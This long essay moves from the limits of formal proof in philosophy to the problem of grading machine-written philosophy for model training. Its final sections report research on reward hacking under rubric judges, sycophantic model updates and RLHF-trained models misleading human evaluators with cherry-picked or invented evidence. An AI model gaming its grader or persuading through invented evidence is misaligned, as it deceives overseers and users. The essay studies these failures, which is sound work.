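Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo present their work as a partial fulfilment of Leibniz's "Calculemus", and add that discussing the concepts, definitions and axioms "remains a human responsibility". An atheist can accept that every step of their proof is valid and still deny axiom 1, for example because neither being left-handed nor not being left-handed seems to be a positive property.

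## Why no checker can settle a philosophical premise

To persuade an atheist who denies one of Gödel's axioms, a philosopher would need premises that the atheist could not reasonably deny. Many eighteenth-century German philosophers hoped to find such premises by imitating geometry. Gava's *Conceptual Analysis and the Analytic Method in Kant's Prize Essay* describes how Christian Wolff and his followers modelled a general method for the sciences, including philosophy, on the proofs in Euclid's *Elements*.

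### The Berlin prize question

The Royal Prussian Academy of Sciences in Berlin made this hope the subject of an essay competition for 1763. According to Kant in the Classroom's *Academy of Sciences Essay Contests*, the Academy asked whether metaphysical truths, including the first principles of theology and morality, "admit of distinct proofs to the same degree as geometrical truths". If they did not, it asked what kind of certainty they had and whether that was enough for complete conviction.

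Moses Mendelssohn won with a mostly optimistic answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moses Mendelssohn*, he held that metaphysics uses the same method as mathematics, the analysis of concepts, and that its concepts are just as certain but harder to see clearly. He admitted that metaphysics had progressed much more slowly, and gave three reasons. It depends more on arbitrary signs, which have no natural connection to what they stand for. Nobody can define one quality without understanding the others. And metaphysicians have to show that the things they describe exist, whereas mathematics remains certain even for someone who doubts that there is an external world.

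One of Mendelssohn's own proofs starts from the fact that he exists but might not have. Such a thing needs a sufficient reason for existing, and he argued that the reason must ultimately lie in something that could not have failed to exist. He summed this up as "I am, therefore there is a God." The argument depends on the principle that everything has a sufficient reason. When PhilPapers, an online database of philosophy, surveyed philosophers in 2020, 36% of those who answered a question about this principle thought it true and 46% thought it false. (These figures, like the others from the survey below, include people who only lean towards an answer.)

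Immanuel Kant came second, and the Academy printed his essay with Mendelssohn's in 1764. Kant argued that mathematicians make their concepts by defining them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Philosophy of Mathematics* gives his example of a trapezium, which he defined as four straight lines enclosing a flat surface so that the opposite sides are not parallel. Nobody can object that a trapezium is really something else, because the definition created the concept. Philosophers instead analyse concepts that people already have. Everyone has a concept of time, for example, so a definition of time is wrong if it misses a feature of that concept. Kant concluded that a philosopher should expect to reach a definition near the end of an inquiry, not start from one. In 1764 he still thought that metaphysics could be certain enough to produce conviction.

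Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) goes further and argues that philosophers cannot have definitions, axioms or demonstrations in the mathematician's sense. Kant imagines asking a philosopher and a geometer what the angles of a triangle add up to. The philosopher can analyse the concepts of a line, an angle and the number three for as long as he likes without learning anything new. The geometer extends one side of the triangle, draws a line parallel to another, compares the angles and soon proves that the triangle's angles add up to two right angles. Kant also thought that an axiom must be immediately certain. He thought "everything which happens has a cause" is not, so a philosopher has to argue for it before using it. He warned against trusting premises so firmly that one sees "no need of constantly returning to them".

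Kant explained the geometer's success by intuition, which for him meant a direct grasp of a particular object, such as a drawn triangle, and not a judgement about a case. That explanation is less convincing now, since Gonthier's formal proof of the four colour theorem uses no pictures. Kant's contrast between made and given concepts is also too sharp. People had an informal idea of computation long before Alonzo Church and Alan Turing defined it in 1936, so the definitions could have been wrong. The two definitions looked very different but turned out to cover exactly the same functions, and almost everyone now accepts them.

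Philosophers still disagree about how to define knowledge. In the 2020 survey, 24% of respondents favoured defining it as justified true belief, although textbooks often say that Gettier's cases refuted that definition in 1963. Another 32% favoured a different definition, and 31% thought that no analysis of knowledge is correct.

### Moore's reversal

Philosophers who disagree about what knowledge is can still agree on which arguments about it are valid. In the brain-in-a-vat argument, let V stand for "I can know that I am not a brain in a vat" and H for "I can know that I have hands". The sceptic's argument and Moore's reply can then be written as two theorems in Lean, where ¬ means "not".

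```
theorem sceptic (V H : Prop)
    (h1 : ¬V → ¬H) (h2 : ¬V) : ¬H :=
  h1 h2

theorem moore (V H : Prop)
    (h1 : ¬V → ¬H) (h2 : H) : V :=
  Classical.byContradiction fun h => h1 h h2
```

Both theorems assume h1, the first premise of the sceptic's argument. The sceptic adds ¬V and concludes ¬H. Moore adds H and concludes V, because h1 and ¬V would together imply ¬H. Both proofs are correct, and Lean's kernel accepts them.

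Moore gave an even shorter argument in a 1939 lecture. He held up one hand and then the other, said "Here is one hand, and here is another", and concluded that there are things outside our minds. In the text reprinted in his *Philosophical Papers* (1962), he calls this proof "perfectly rigorous" and says it meets three conditions: the premise is different from the conclusion, the conclusion follows from it, and he knew the premise to be true. A proof assistant can confirm that the conclusion follows. It can also confirm that the premise and the conclusion are different statements, though the shortened version of Anselm's argument showed that this is a weak test. It cannot confirm that Moore knew he had hands, which is what a sceptic would deny.

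Lycan concludes in *Moore Against the New Skeptics* that a proof can only be "an invitation to compare plausibility". His example is the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart, who argued that time is unreal. If McTaggart was right, Moore did not have his breakfast before his lunch. But Moore remembered having breakfast first, whereas McTaggart needed an abstract premise about what kind of property being past is, and his only evidence for it was that it seemed true to him. Lycan thinks Moore's belief is easily the more plausible, and that no purely philosophical premise can ever outweigh a plain piece of common sense, although scientists can correct common sense because they bring evidence.

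Lycan is right that a valid argument leaves the reader free to reject a premise. His claim that common sense always wins is less convincing, because it is itself an abstract philosophical principle, and by his own standard nobody should put much weight on those.

Barry Stroud described a case in which Moore's kind of reply clearly fails. Someone has murdered a duke in a country house. An apprentice detective gets a list of the people who were there, rules out all of them except the butler, and announces that he knows the butler did it. His master points out that the list may be incomplete. It would be absurd for the apprentice to reply that the list must be complete because he knows the butler did it, since his whole case against the butler depends on the list.

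Moore is in the apprentice's position if seeing his hands gives him knowledge only when he already has an independent reason to think that nothing is deceiving him. Some philosophers deny that he needs such a reason. According to PhilPapers' *Dogmatist and Moorean Replies to Skepticism*, they hold that perception can justify his belief that he has hands, and that he can use that belief to reject the idea that he is massively deceived. The two sides then disagree about when experience justifies a belief. That is a new premise, and either side could write an argument about it in Lean too.

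Other philosophers reject the premise that Moore and the sceptic share. It relies on the principle that, roughly, if you know one thing and know that it implies another, you know the other as well. Roush calls this closure of knowledge under known implication. In 1970 Fred Dretske objected with the example of a zoo visitor who sees striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras" and seems to know that they are zebras. If they are zebras, they are not cleverly painted mules. But she has done nothing to rule out painted mules, so Dretske denied that she knows they are not painted mules. Many philosophers find it stranger to deny closure than to say that she does know this.

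### What validity does to probabilities

Probabilities make Lycan's comparison more exact. Because the sceptic's argument is valid, its two premises and the claim that I can know that I have hands cannot all be true. At most two of the three are true in any possible situation, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 2:

P(shared premise) + P(I can't know about the vat) + P(I can know about my hands) ≤ 2.

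Suppose a reader first gives the three claims probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.99. These add up to 2.79, but the total can be at most 2 if her opinions are consistent, so she has to lower it by at least 0.79. The sceptic would lower the claim about hands to 0.2. Moore would lower the claim that she cannot know that she is not a brain in a vat to 0.11. Dretske would lower the shared premise. Any of these changes would make her opinions consistent, and logic gives her no reason to prefer one.

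The same reasoning limits what a longer argument can establish. Suppose that an argument has five premises, each with a probability of 0.9. Each premise is false with probability 0.1, so the probability that at least one is false is no more than 5 × 0.1. The probability that all five are true is therefore at least

1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

If the argument is valid, its conclusion must be at least that probable. The worst case is one in which no two premises are ever false together. If the premises are independent, the probability that all five are true is

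0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

The conclusion might be more probable than this, because it might be true for some other reason, but the argument gives it no further support. With ten such premises, the guaranteed minimum falls to zero, and the figure for independent premises falls to about 0.35.

Checking the steps perfectly does not raise either number, because both are calculated on the assumption that the argument is valid. Suppose a reader is only 95% sure that the steps of the five-premise argument are right. The premises are independent, so the chance that the steps are right and the premises are all true is about 0.56. A proof assistant could raise this to 0.59. She would gain more from a good reason to raise her confidence in one premise from 0.9 to 0.99, which would raise the 0.59 to 0.65. In mathematics, the premises are usually so nearly certain that almost all the risk is in the steps, which is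 why a kernel is so valuable there.

Few people could say whether their confidence in closure is 0.9 or 0.8, so such numbers don't deserve much weight. But the limits hold for any numbers, including a reader's vague estimates.

### What supports a premise

Philosophers can still make a premise more or less credible. One common way is to describe a case, such as Dretske's zebras, and ask what seems true of it. Moral philosophers do this with runaway trolleys. In the standard case, a trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the 2020 survey, 63% of philosophers thought one ought to switch it, and 13% thought one ought not to. In another case, one can save the five only by pushing a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. Here 22% thought one ought to push him, and 56% thought one ought not to.

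These judgements conflict with the principle that one should always save the greater number, which recommends both switching and pushing. A philosopher might replace it with a principle that forbids using a person's body as a means of saving others. That fits both cases, since the body of the man pushed from the footbridge stops the trolley, while the person on the side track plays no part in saving the five. Judith Jarvis Thomson described a side track that loops back towards the five, so that switching saves them only because the trolley hits the one person and stops. She thought a bit of extra track could hardly make switching wrong. If she is right, the new principle needs changing too.

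The philosopher John Rawls called the goal of this back-and-forth reflective equilibrium, a state in which someone's principles and her judgements about cases fit together. Software can help test whether the principles and judgements are consistent, but two people can use the method carefully and still reach different conclusions. One may keep the simple principle about saving the greater number and decide that her reluctance to push the man is a mistake, while the other keeps the judgement against pushing him and accepts a messier principle. Both sets of beliefs may be consistent, and checking them with a proof assistant would not show which to accept.

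Philosophers also use inference to the best explanation, as scientists do. My experience is stable and orderly. A world of ordinary objects would explain this, and so would a supercomputer that simulates such a world, but the computer hypothesis seems more complicated because it needs both a simulation and a machine to run it. A sceptic can reply that nobody has shown that the simpler explanation is more likely to be true when the evidence would be the same either way. Scientists face that question too, but they can usually look for evidence that would favour one theory, whereas the computer hypothesis is designed so that no such evidence exists.

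Philosophers disagree about these methods as well as the results. In the survey, half of those who answered counted intuition-based philosophy among the most useful or important methods, and 29% rejected it. For experimental philosophy, which includes asking many people about cases like Gettier's, 33% were in favour and 36% against.

### How far philosophers disagree

The 2020 survey went to 7,685 philosophers who publish in English or work in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed it. The table lists the two most popular answers to some of the questions. Respondents could endorse more than one.

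| Question | Most popular | Second |
|---|---|---|
| The external world | It exists and we can know about it: 80% | It depends on minds: 7% |
| Strongest reply to scepticism about it | Pragmatic: 23% | Inference to the best explanation: 22% |
| God | Atheism: 67% | Theism: 19% |
| Moral facts | There are some: 62% | There are none: 26% |
| Free will | Compatible with determinism: 59% | We have it, and it is not compatible: 19% |
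| Ethical theory | Virtue ethics: 37% | Duty-based ethics: 32% |

The first two rows support Chalmers's point that the consensus about the external world is somewhat misleading, since no single reply to scepticism had the support of even a quarter of respondents. Moore's style of reply, which the survey called "dogmatist", got 13%.

Philosophers do not seem to change their minds much either. Among people who answered both this survey and the 2009 one, support for most positions shifted by less than two percentage points, though this net figure could hide people moving in opposite directions. A survey like this also exaggerates disagreement, because it mostly covers questions that are still open. It did not include, for example, the settled question of whether a valid argument can have true premises and a false conclusion.

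In his 2003 Gifford Lectures, Peter van Inwagen suggested judging a philosophical argument by imagining an ideal advocate and an ideal opponent debating it with unlimited time. Their audience is intelligent and patient and has no opinion about the conclusion. The argument succeeds if it would convince the audience, even if it never persuades the opponent. The proof that two even numbers have an even sum would pass this test at once. Van Inwagen doubted that any argument for a substantive philosophical thesis would. If one did, he reasoned, far more philosophers would accept its conclusion than currently accept any such thesis.

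This test is so demanding that an argument that raised the audience's confidence from 0.5 to 0.7 would fail it, though most philosophers would be proud to have written that argument. Van Inwagen's argument for pessimism probably fails too, because pessimism is itself a philosophical thesis that many philosophers reject. His thesis could still be true, and the survey gives it a good deal of support.

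In the paper that compares Hilbert's problems with Russell's, Chalmers similarly argues that an opponent of a philosophical argument can usually deny one of its premises without giving up much, so the argument leads to more sophisticated disagreement instead of agreement. He considers several explanations, including that philosophers are further from their data than scientists are and that some disputes are merely verbal, but he doubts that any one of them is enough. In 1785, Mendelssohn wrote that he was inclined to explain all the controversies of the philosophical schools as merely verbal disputes.

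Chalmers has suggested testing whether a dispute is verbal by banning the disputed word. If Moore and the sceptic may no longer say "know", they can still ask whether it is reasonable to be confident that one has hands. A sceptic who says yes, and only meant that nobody can be absolutely certain, hardly disagrees with Moore. A sceptic who says no still disagrees with him, and no definition of "know" will settle their disagreement.

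### Disputes over axioms, and questions that became sciences

Mathematicians also argue about their starting points. In 1904 Ernst Zermelo relied on the axiom of choice, now one of Lean's three standard axioms, to pick a member from each of infinitely many sets without a rule for choosing. Émile Borel and other leading mathematicians objected. Twenty years later Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used the axiom to prove that one can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Anyone who finds that incredible can reason as Moore did and reject the axiom. Most mathematicians accept the result and keep using the axiom.

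The axiom matters even for the two theorems about the vat. Moore's proof assumes the opposite of what he wants to prove and derives a contradiction. In Lean, this step relies on the law that every statement is either true or false, which is derived from Lean's axiom of choice. The sceptic's proof needs no axioms. Intuitionists, who reject that law as a general principle, would therefore accept the sceptic's theorem but only a weaker version of Moore's. In the 2020 survey, 26% of philosophers favoured a non-classical logic, and 12% thought that some contradictions are true. Some philosophers therefore dispute the rules of inference too, although far fewer do than dispute the premises of a typical philosophical argument.

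The continuum hypothesis, a harder case, says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Gödel showed in the late 1930s that the standard axioms of set theory cannot disprove it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it either, assuming the axioms are consistent. Gödel thought the hypothesis was still either true or false, and hoped that mathematicians would find new axioms to decide it. He suggested that they might come to accept an axiom because its consequences were fruitful, which is reasoning close to inference to the best explanation. In the survey, 38% of philosophers said the hypothesis has a definite truth value, 29% said it does not, and the rest gave other answers.

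Mathematics has a philosophical problem at its foundations that a proof checker's kernel cannot solve, but very little of mathematics depends on the answer. A number theorist can spend a whole career without needing to know whether the continuum hypothesis is true, while a philosopher who writes about knowledge has to rely on disputed premises from the start.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson goes further and holds that philosophy differs from the other sciences no more than they differ from one another. He thinks intuitions about cases are ordinary judgements. Someone who sees a rock roll into a bush can work out that it would have reached the lake if the bush had not been there, and judging what Gettier's characters would know takes the same sort of skill. He also objects to the idea that evidence must be acceptable to everyone in a dispute. If it had to be, a stubborn enough opponent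 could veto any premise in geology, and geologists would have no evidence either.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks philosophy is hopeless just because its premises can be denied, since any premise can be denied. Philosophy differs from science in how often competent people deny its premises. Few geologists deny that the Earth is billions of years old, but the survey found substantial minority views on most philosophical questions. Williamson may be right that this is a difference of degree and that philosophers should be more rigorous, but the difference is large, and it matters to anyone deciding whether to believe an argument.

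Another objection is historical. In August 2026, Kaufman wrote in *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* that every significant philosophical subject has seen credible disagreement for millennia, and that philosophy will never produce a "pile of truths". A commenter replied that this is a selection effect. Philosophers used to ask whether matter is made of atoms, whether the complexity of living things requires a designer and whether the universe had a beginning. Such questions moved into the sciences once people had made enough progress on them, and philosophy kept the unresolved ones.

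The commenter makes the stronger case. In one of his examples, Kaufman also wrongly describes functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, as a dead theory that excitement about AI has revived. Functionalism was already the most popular answer to the survey's question about consciousness, with 33%, two years before ChatGPT appeared.

Experiment settled the question of whether atoms exist, not philosophical reasoning from premises that everyone accepted. In about 1908, Jean Perrin measured how tiny particles move in a liquid and found what atomic theory predicted, after which even the prominent sceptic Wilhelm Ostwald gave in. A premise that nobody can test today might become testable in the same way. That gives some hope for claims about how minds work, but less for the claim that perception justifies beliefs only with independent support, because nobody has proposed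 an experiment whose result both sides would accept.

### Whether "it follows from the axioms" is enough

People who accept that mathematicians dispute axioms often say these disputes do little harm, because mathematicians count a proof that something follows from the axioms as a result, while philosophers usually want to know whether the premises are true.

Geometry supports the point about mathematicians. Kant's proof about the angles of a triangle uses a parallel line, so it depends on Euclid's axiom about parallels. Half a century later, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky developed a geometry that denies the axiom, in which the angles of every triangle add up to less than two right angles. Mathematicians were able to keep both geometries, and left physicists to find out which one describes space.

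But mathematicians care more about truth than the reply suggests. Nearly all of them believe there are infinitely many primes, not just that this follows from some axioms. If the axioms of arithmetic implied that there were only finitely many, mathematicians would change the axioms. They also trust that their axioms are consistent, and Gödel proved that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

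Conditional results in philosophy are also more valuable than the reply implies. The theorem about population ethics is one, and philosophers value it although it leaves open which of its four claims to give up. A. B. Jimenez-Cordero, another commenter on Kaufman's post, suggests that philosophy accumulates knowledge of the problems that each theory faces. Behaviourists, for instance, say that being in pain is behaving, or tending to behave, in certain ways. They have to explain what Hilary Putnam called super-spartans, imaginary people who feel pain but have trained themselves never to show it. Knowing what follows from what is a large part of understanding, which 56% of respondents to the 2020 survey chose as the most important aim of philosophy, while 42% chose truth or knowledge and some chose both.

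Mathematicians and philosophers both want truth and value conditionals, but a conditional usually leaves more unanswered in philosophy. In the early 1960s John Wetzel asked whether a collection of smooth functions on the complex numbers must be no larger than the set of whole numbers if, at each point, its functions take no more different values than there are whole numbers. Paul Erdős proved that the answer is yes if the continuum hypothesis is false and no if it is true. Mathematicians regard this as a beautiful and complete solution. The corresponding result about the brain in a vat is that, given the shared premise, the sceptic is right if nobody can know that they are not a brain in a vat, and Moore is right if he can know that he has hands. Moore and the sceptic could both have accepted that before they started arguing.

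## Grading philosophy without an answer key

A developer training a language model to write better proofs can check them with the proof checker Lean. For philosophy, the developer has to find a person, a program or another model to read each essay and score it. Training then makes the model more likely to write whatever scores well. If graders mostly reward their own tastes, the model will learn those tastes, so it matters how much graders agree and what they respond to.

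### How far people agree

Philosophers who disagree about a conclusion can sometimes agree that an argument for it is bad. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) relied on this in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, for which they collected 951 critiques of 442 short texts, each defending a position in ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind or a similar subject. Raters gave each critique an overall mark, as well as marks between 0 and 1 for qualities such as how central its target is to the position, how strongly it attacks that target and whether its claims are correct.

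One of the texts claims to derive a moral "ought" from purely descriptive premises, which many philosophers think is impossible:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

Three raters gave overall marks of 0, 0 and 0.05 to a critique that said line 1 already contains an "ought", when line 1 only reports what somebody believes. The same raters gave 0.95, 1 and 1 to a critique that located the moral content in line 2, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. To give these marks, the raters did not have to agree about whether an "ought" can ever follow from an "is".

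To measure agreement across the collection, Cooper and colleagues averaged the gaps between two raters' marks, giving the overall mark half the weight. A result of 0 means perfect agreement. Emery Cooper rated nearly every critique, so the table compares three other people's marks with hers, and then compares GPT-5's marks with hers on the same critiques. GPT-5 was the best model they tested.

| Other rater | Critiques in common | Rater's average gap from Cooper | GPT-5's average gap from Cooper |
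|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

The people's marks were closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were, but their gaps are not small on a scale from 0 to 1. Discussion also reduced disagreement among raters. On a test set of 52 critiques, six raters first worked separately and then met for seven or eight hours. They were supposed to change a mark only for reasons to do with the argument itself. Each rater's average gap from the group's final average fell from between 0.081 and 0.127 before the meetings to between 0.058 and 0.069 afterwards. Most of the large disagreements arose because people read a text differently. Three stayed large, and one of those was about whether an imagined case was intuitively compelling, a question that also leaves many philosophical disputes over premises unresolved.

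These figures are probably close to the best that human graders can do. Four of the six raters helped write the study, and they had a detailed marking guide. The collection also contains many plainly weak critiques, which are easy to agree on.

Graders did much worse in a study of legal arguments, *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026). Two law graduates read pairs of arguments that different models had written for the same side of a case, and picked the one more likely to persuade a judge. They made the same choice in 100 of 180 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance. The question was harder than Cooper's, because the graduates had to predict somebody else's reaction, and two fluent arguments for the same side may not differ much in quality. But a developer choosing between two of a model's essays faces much the same difficulty.

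Referees for philosophy journals can also disagree about a paper. Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* (2026) describes a doctoral student whose paper went to two referees. One wrote detailed comments and recommended substantial revisions, while the other recommended rejection, and the journal rejected the paper. One case doesn't show how often referees disagree. The article is about referees' illicit use of AI, so AI may have written at least part of one of the reports.

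### Models as judges

Cooper and colleagues needed five to fifteen minutes to grade even a short critique. At ten minutes each, one person would need about eight years of full-time work to grade 100,000 critiques. Training a model can easily use that many grades, so developers usually have a language model do the grading.

Cooper and colleagues tested how well models judge critiques by giving them pairs about the same text. A model lost points when it ranked a pair in the opposite order from Cooper, and lost more if she had seen a big difference between them. GPT-5's average loss was 0.080, a little under half the 0.173 expected from random guessing. Some of the smaller models did no better than guessing. Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument an overall mark of 0.9, after explaining at length that line 1 "smuggles in normative content".

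All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. But the collection may make models look like better judges than they are. The long critiques that the researchers wrote are almost always strong, and those by models are more often weak, so a judge could do fairly well by recognising the style. Other researchers already use the collection as a benchmark. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) scores models by how closely their marks match one reference rater's, so a model loses points for disagreeing with that rater even when it has a good reason.

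Model judges also have trouble with claims that have little support. *ReviewScore* tested how well models agreed with human annotators about which points in peer reviews were misinformed. It measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Most models scored between 0.3 and 0.4. Agreement was lowest for bare claims, where some models scored close to 0. These claims often lacked evidence and depended on value judgements, much like the premises of a philosophical argument.

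Agreement between two models is easier to get, but it is weaker evidence. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), nine models defended positions on 200 dilemmas, and two other models judged whether the defences met standard criteria for good arguments. The judges agreed closely about failures, which the study takes as a sign that they were detecting something real. But most of the nine models hardly ever failed. Judges that pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither is good at noticing bad arguments, and judges that miss the same flaws will also agree.

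Models' views may vary less than people's. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) compared how simulated and real physicists and philosophers of science responded to 30 statements about science. The average views were very similar, but the models' responses varied less. A panel of model judges could therefore match philosophers' average opinion and still make a controversial premise look less controversial than it is.

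A more serious problem is that model judges seem to favor model-written text. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) had models write sections of academic papers and compared them with the sections human experts had published. When a model judge saw both versions, it picked the model's as better in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writer and the set-up. When it scored each version against criteria that a model had written, the model's version won every time. Some of the published sections may have been worse, but it is hard to believe that all of them were.

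The same researchers then tuned the criteria on a set of sections written by human experts, and the order reversed on new papers. The tuned criteria may capture what makes academic writing good, or they may only pick out features typical of human writing. A model in training could also learn to imitate those features.

### Tests of machine-written philosophy

Another approach is to test how people respond to philosophy written by a machine. An early test used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and his colleagues trained it further on most of Daniel Dennett's writings, then asked the model and Dennett the same ten philosophical questions. Participants saw Dennett's answer to each question alongside four from the model and tried to pick out his. Splintered Mind's *Results* (2022) reports the findings, and a journal article followed in 2023.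 Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, although the researchers had expected at least 80%. The 302 blog readers did about as well, at 48%, while 98 people recruited online scored 24%.

The experiment tested whether a model could sound like a particular philosopher for a paragraph or so, not whether its arguments were good. An answer can sound like Dennett and still be a bad argument for something Dennett believed.

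Models can now write whole papers with some help. In August 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article submitted by Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, knowing that Claude had written most of it. Goldstein explains in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article* that he supplied the thesis and worked with Claude "the way a heavy-handed supervisor writes with a PhD student". He narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and edited some of the prose.

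The article shows what a professional philosopher and a model can produce together, but it is hard to say how good it would have been without Goldstein. The editor-in-chief also regarded the publication as an experiment, so it wasn't a blind test. Later that month the journal banned AI-authored content, according to Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*.

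The AI Philosophy Competition should provide more systematic evidence. Daily Nous' *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest* reports that Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell of the National University of Singapore set it up to "gauge the philosophical capabilities of AI". Entrants could submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic. AI had to write most of each essay, though people could guide it, and entrants had to explain how they produced their essays. Entries closed on 31 October 2026, and the organisers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

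The panel includes Chalmers and Easwaran, whose work on progress and on transferable proofs came up earlier, along with John Hawthorne, Matthew Mandelkern, Rachel Sterken, Herman Cappelen, Branden Fitelson, Hilary Greaves, Daniel Greco, Cian Dorr, Jake Nebel and Christian Tarsney. In *AI Philosophy Competition*, a post on his blog Leiter Reports, Brian Leiter calls them good judges but worries that they lean towards technical areas, where one might expect models to do better. He jokes that if the panel finds AI-assisted formal epistemology (the mathematical study of knowledge and belief) as good as the real thing, departments can stop hiring formal epistemologists.

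Leiter's worry is reasonable. In technical philosophy, more of the argument consists of checkable steps, and models are already very good at those. If a technical essay wins, it will be hard to tell whether models are better at that kind of philosophy or the panel just likes it more. But entrants could choose any topic, and several judges also work on ethics.

The competition's rules also limit what its results can show. The judges will rank essays they know are mainly by AI, without comparing them blind with essays by people. Entrants could also generate hundreds of essays and submit the best, so a brilliant winner would show what a model can do when a skilled person chooses from its work. It would not show that the model can identify which of its own essays is brilliant, which it would need to do to improve without human graders.

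### Rewarding a proof and rewarding an essay

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. Suppose a model writes eight attempts at a proof in Lean that if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true. Lean accepts two of them. Each of these gets a reward of 1 and the other six get 0, so the average is 0.25. A common training method compares each attempt with this average:

accepted attempts: 1 − 0.25 = 0.75
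rejected attempts: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

The method then makes the model more likely to write attempts like those with positive numbers and less likely to write attempts like the others. (Most versions also rescale the numbers.) After training on many thousands of theorems, the model writes correct proofs more often. Sounding confident does not help an attempt, because tone does not affect Lean's check. The model can earn more reward only by writing proofs that work, or by exploiting a bug or a badly written theorem statement.

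Now suppose that the model writes essays on the brain in a vat. A second model marks each essay against a list of criteria, such as whether it states the sceptic's premises fairly and answers the best objection to its own view. The training method is the same as before, but the reward now comes from a judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's mark as a sum:

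mark = true quality + bias + noise.

Suppose one essay has a true quality of 0.7 and gets a mark of 0.7. Another has a true quality of 0.6, but the judge overrates confident prose and gives it 0.8. The average mark is 0.75, so the better essay is 0.05 below the average and the worse one is 0.05 above it. Training therefore moves the model towards the worse essay. Random noise in the marks tends to cancel out over thousands of essays, but a bias pushes the model in the same direction every time.

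This is hard to detect because nobody can observe the true quality of an essay. Wang and colleagues addressed the problem by introducing a known bias. They trained a small model on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions, and added a bonus to the judge's mark whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as self-praise. In six of the eight combinations of task and feature, the model learned to produce the feature and its total reward kept rising, while the mark without the bonus levelled off or fell. On a test of health questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

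The bonus was artificial and large, so these numbers don't measure how much damage an ordinary judge's biases do. But ordinary judges can be fooled too. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026), in *PReMISE*, warn that vague criteria such as "helpful and factual" can reward polished answers that invent facts. When they wrote answers designed to exploit a judge, 46.4% got high scores. Improving the criteria reduced this to 36.0%.

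According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), earlier research found that human raters tend to prefer answers that match their existing beliefs, and OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had become too flattering. Raters' bias toward their own beliefs would be especially hard to correct in philosophy. A grader convinced by Moore may sincerely think essays that side with Moore are better argued, and no agreed answer would reveal the mistake.

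Developers can therefore learn very little from a rising mark during training. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) makes this point, and uses two separate models to check whether its training improved the answers. The checks showed small gains, such as a rise in the average mark from 0.743 to 0.755 in one setting. But the checking models had a correct answer to compare each response with, which they would not have for an essay on scepticism.

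Gains can also be smaller when a different judge does the grading. In *Autorubric* (2026), the average mark rose from 0.756 to 0.795 with the judge used in training, but from 0.772 to 0.795 with an independent judge. With only 81 prompts, the difference between the two judges could easily be due to chance. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports rising rewards on both training questions and new ones, but the researchers had not yet compared their judge with people or another model, and they call its reliability an open question.

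### Persuasive without being right

When judges grade philosophy, their most important bias is towards persuasive arguments. A good judge will usually find a good argument persuasive, but an argument can also persuade by hiding its weakest premise.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used tasks with right answers so they could compare being right with seeming right. In one task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice, and in the other it wrote programs. They trained the models with rewards meant to imitate human approval, then asked people to evaluate the results, with three minutes per question and ten per program.

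People approved of the trained models' work 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the work was barely more likely to be correct. With one of the two rewards used for the story questions, people accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41%. Some of the arguments used evidence that was cherry-picked from the story or invented.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on how far this result applies to ordinary training. They found what they consider major bugs in the code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but during training the model received only the first 482. The reward model that scored its answers was given none of the story. As a result, the model often lacked the text it needed to answer correctly, and the reward model could not be used to check answers against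 the story. When Chandna and colleagues corrected these problems for one version of the story task, the answers became more accurate as the reward rose. They did not repeat the part of the study with human evaluators. Wen's team replied that cutting off long texts is common, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to read it.

Chandna and colleagues are right that the study provides little evidence about what happens when a grader can check the facts. But the buggy version may be more relevant to philosophy, because a grader reading an essay on scepticism can't look up whether its disputed premise is true, just as the reward model couldn't look up what happened in the story. When neither the writer nor the grader has access to the answer, training can improve little except how convincing the argument seems.

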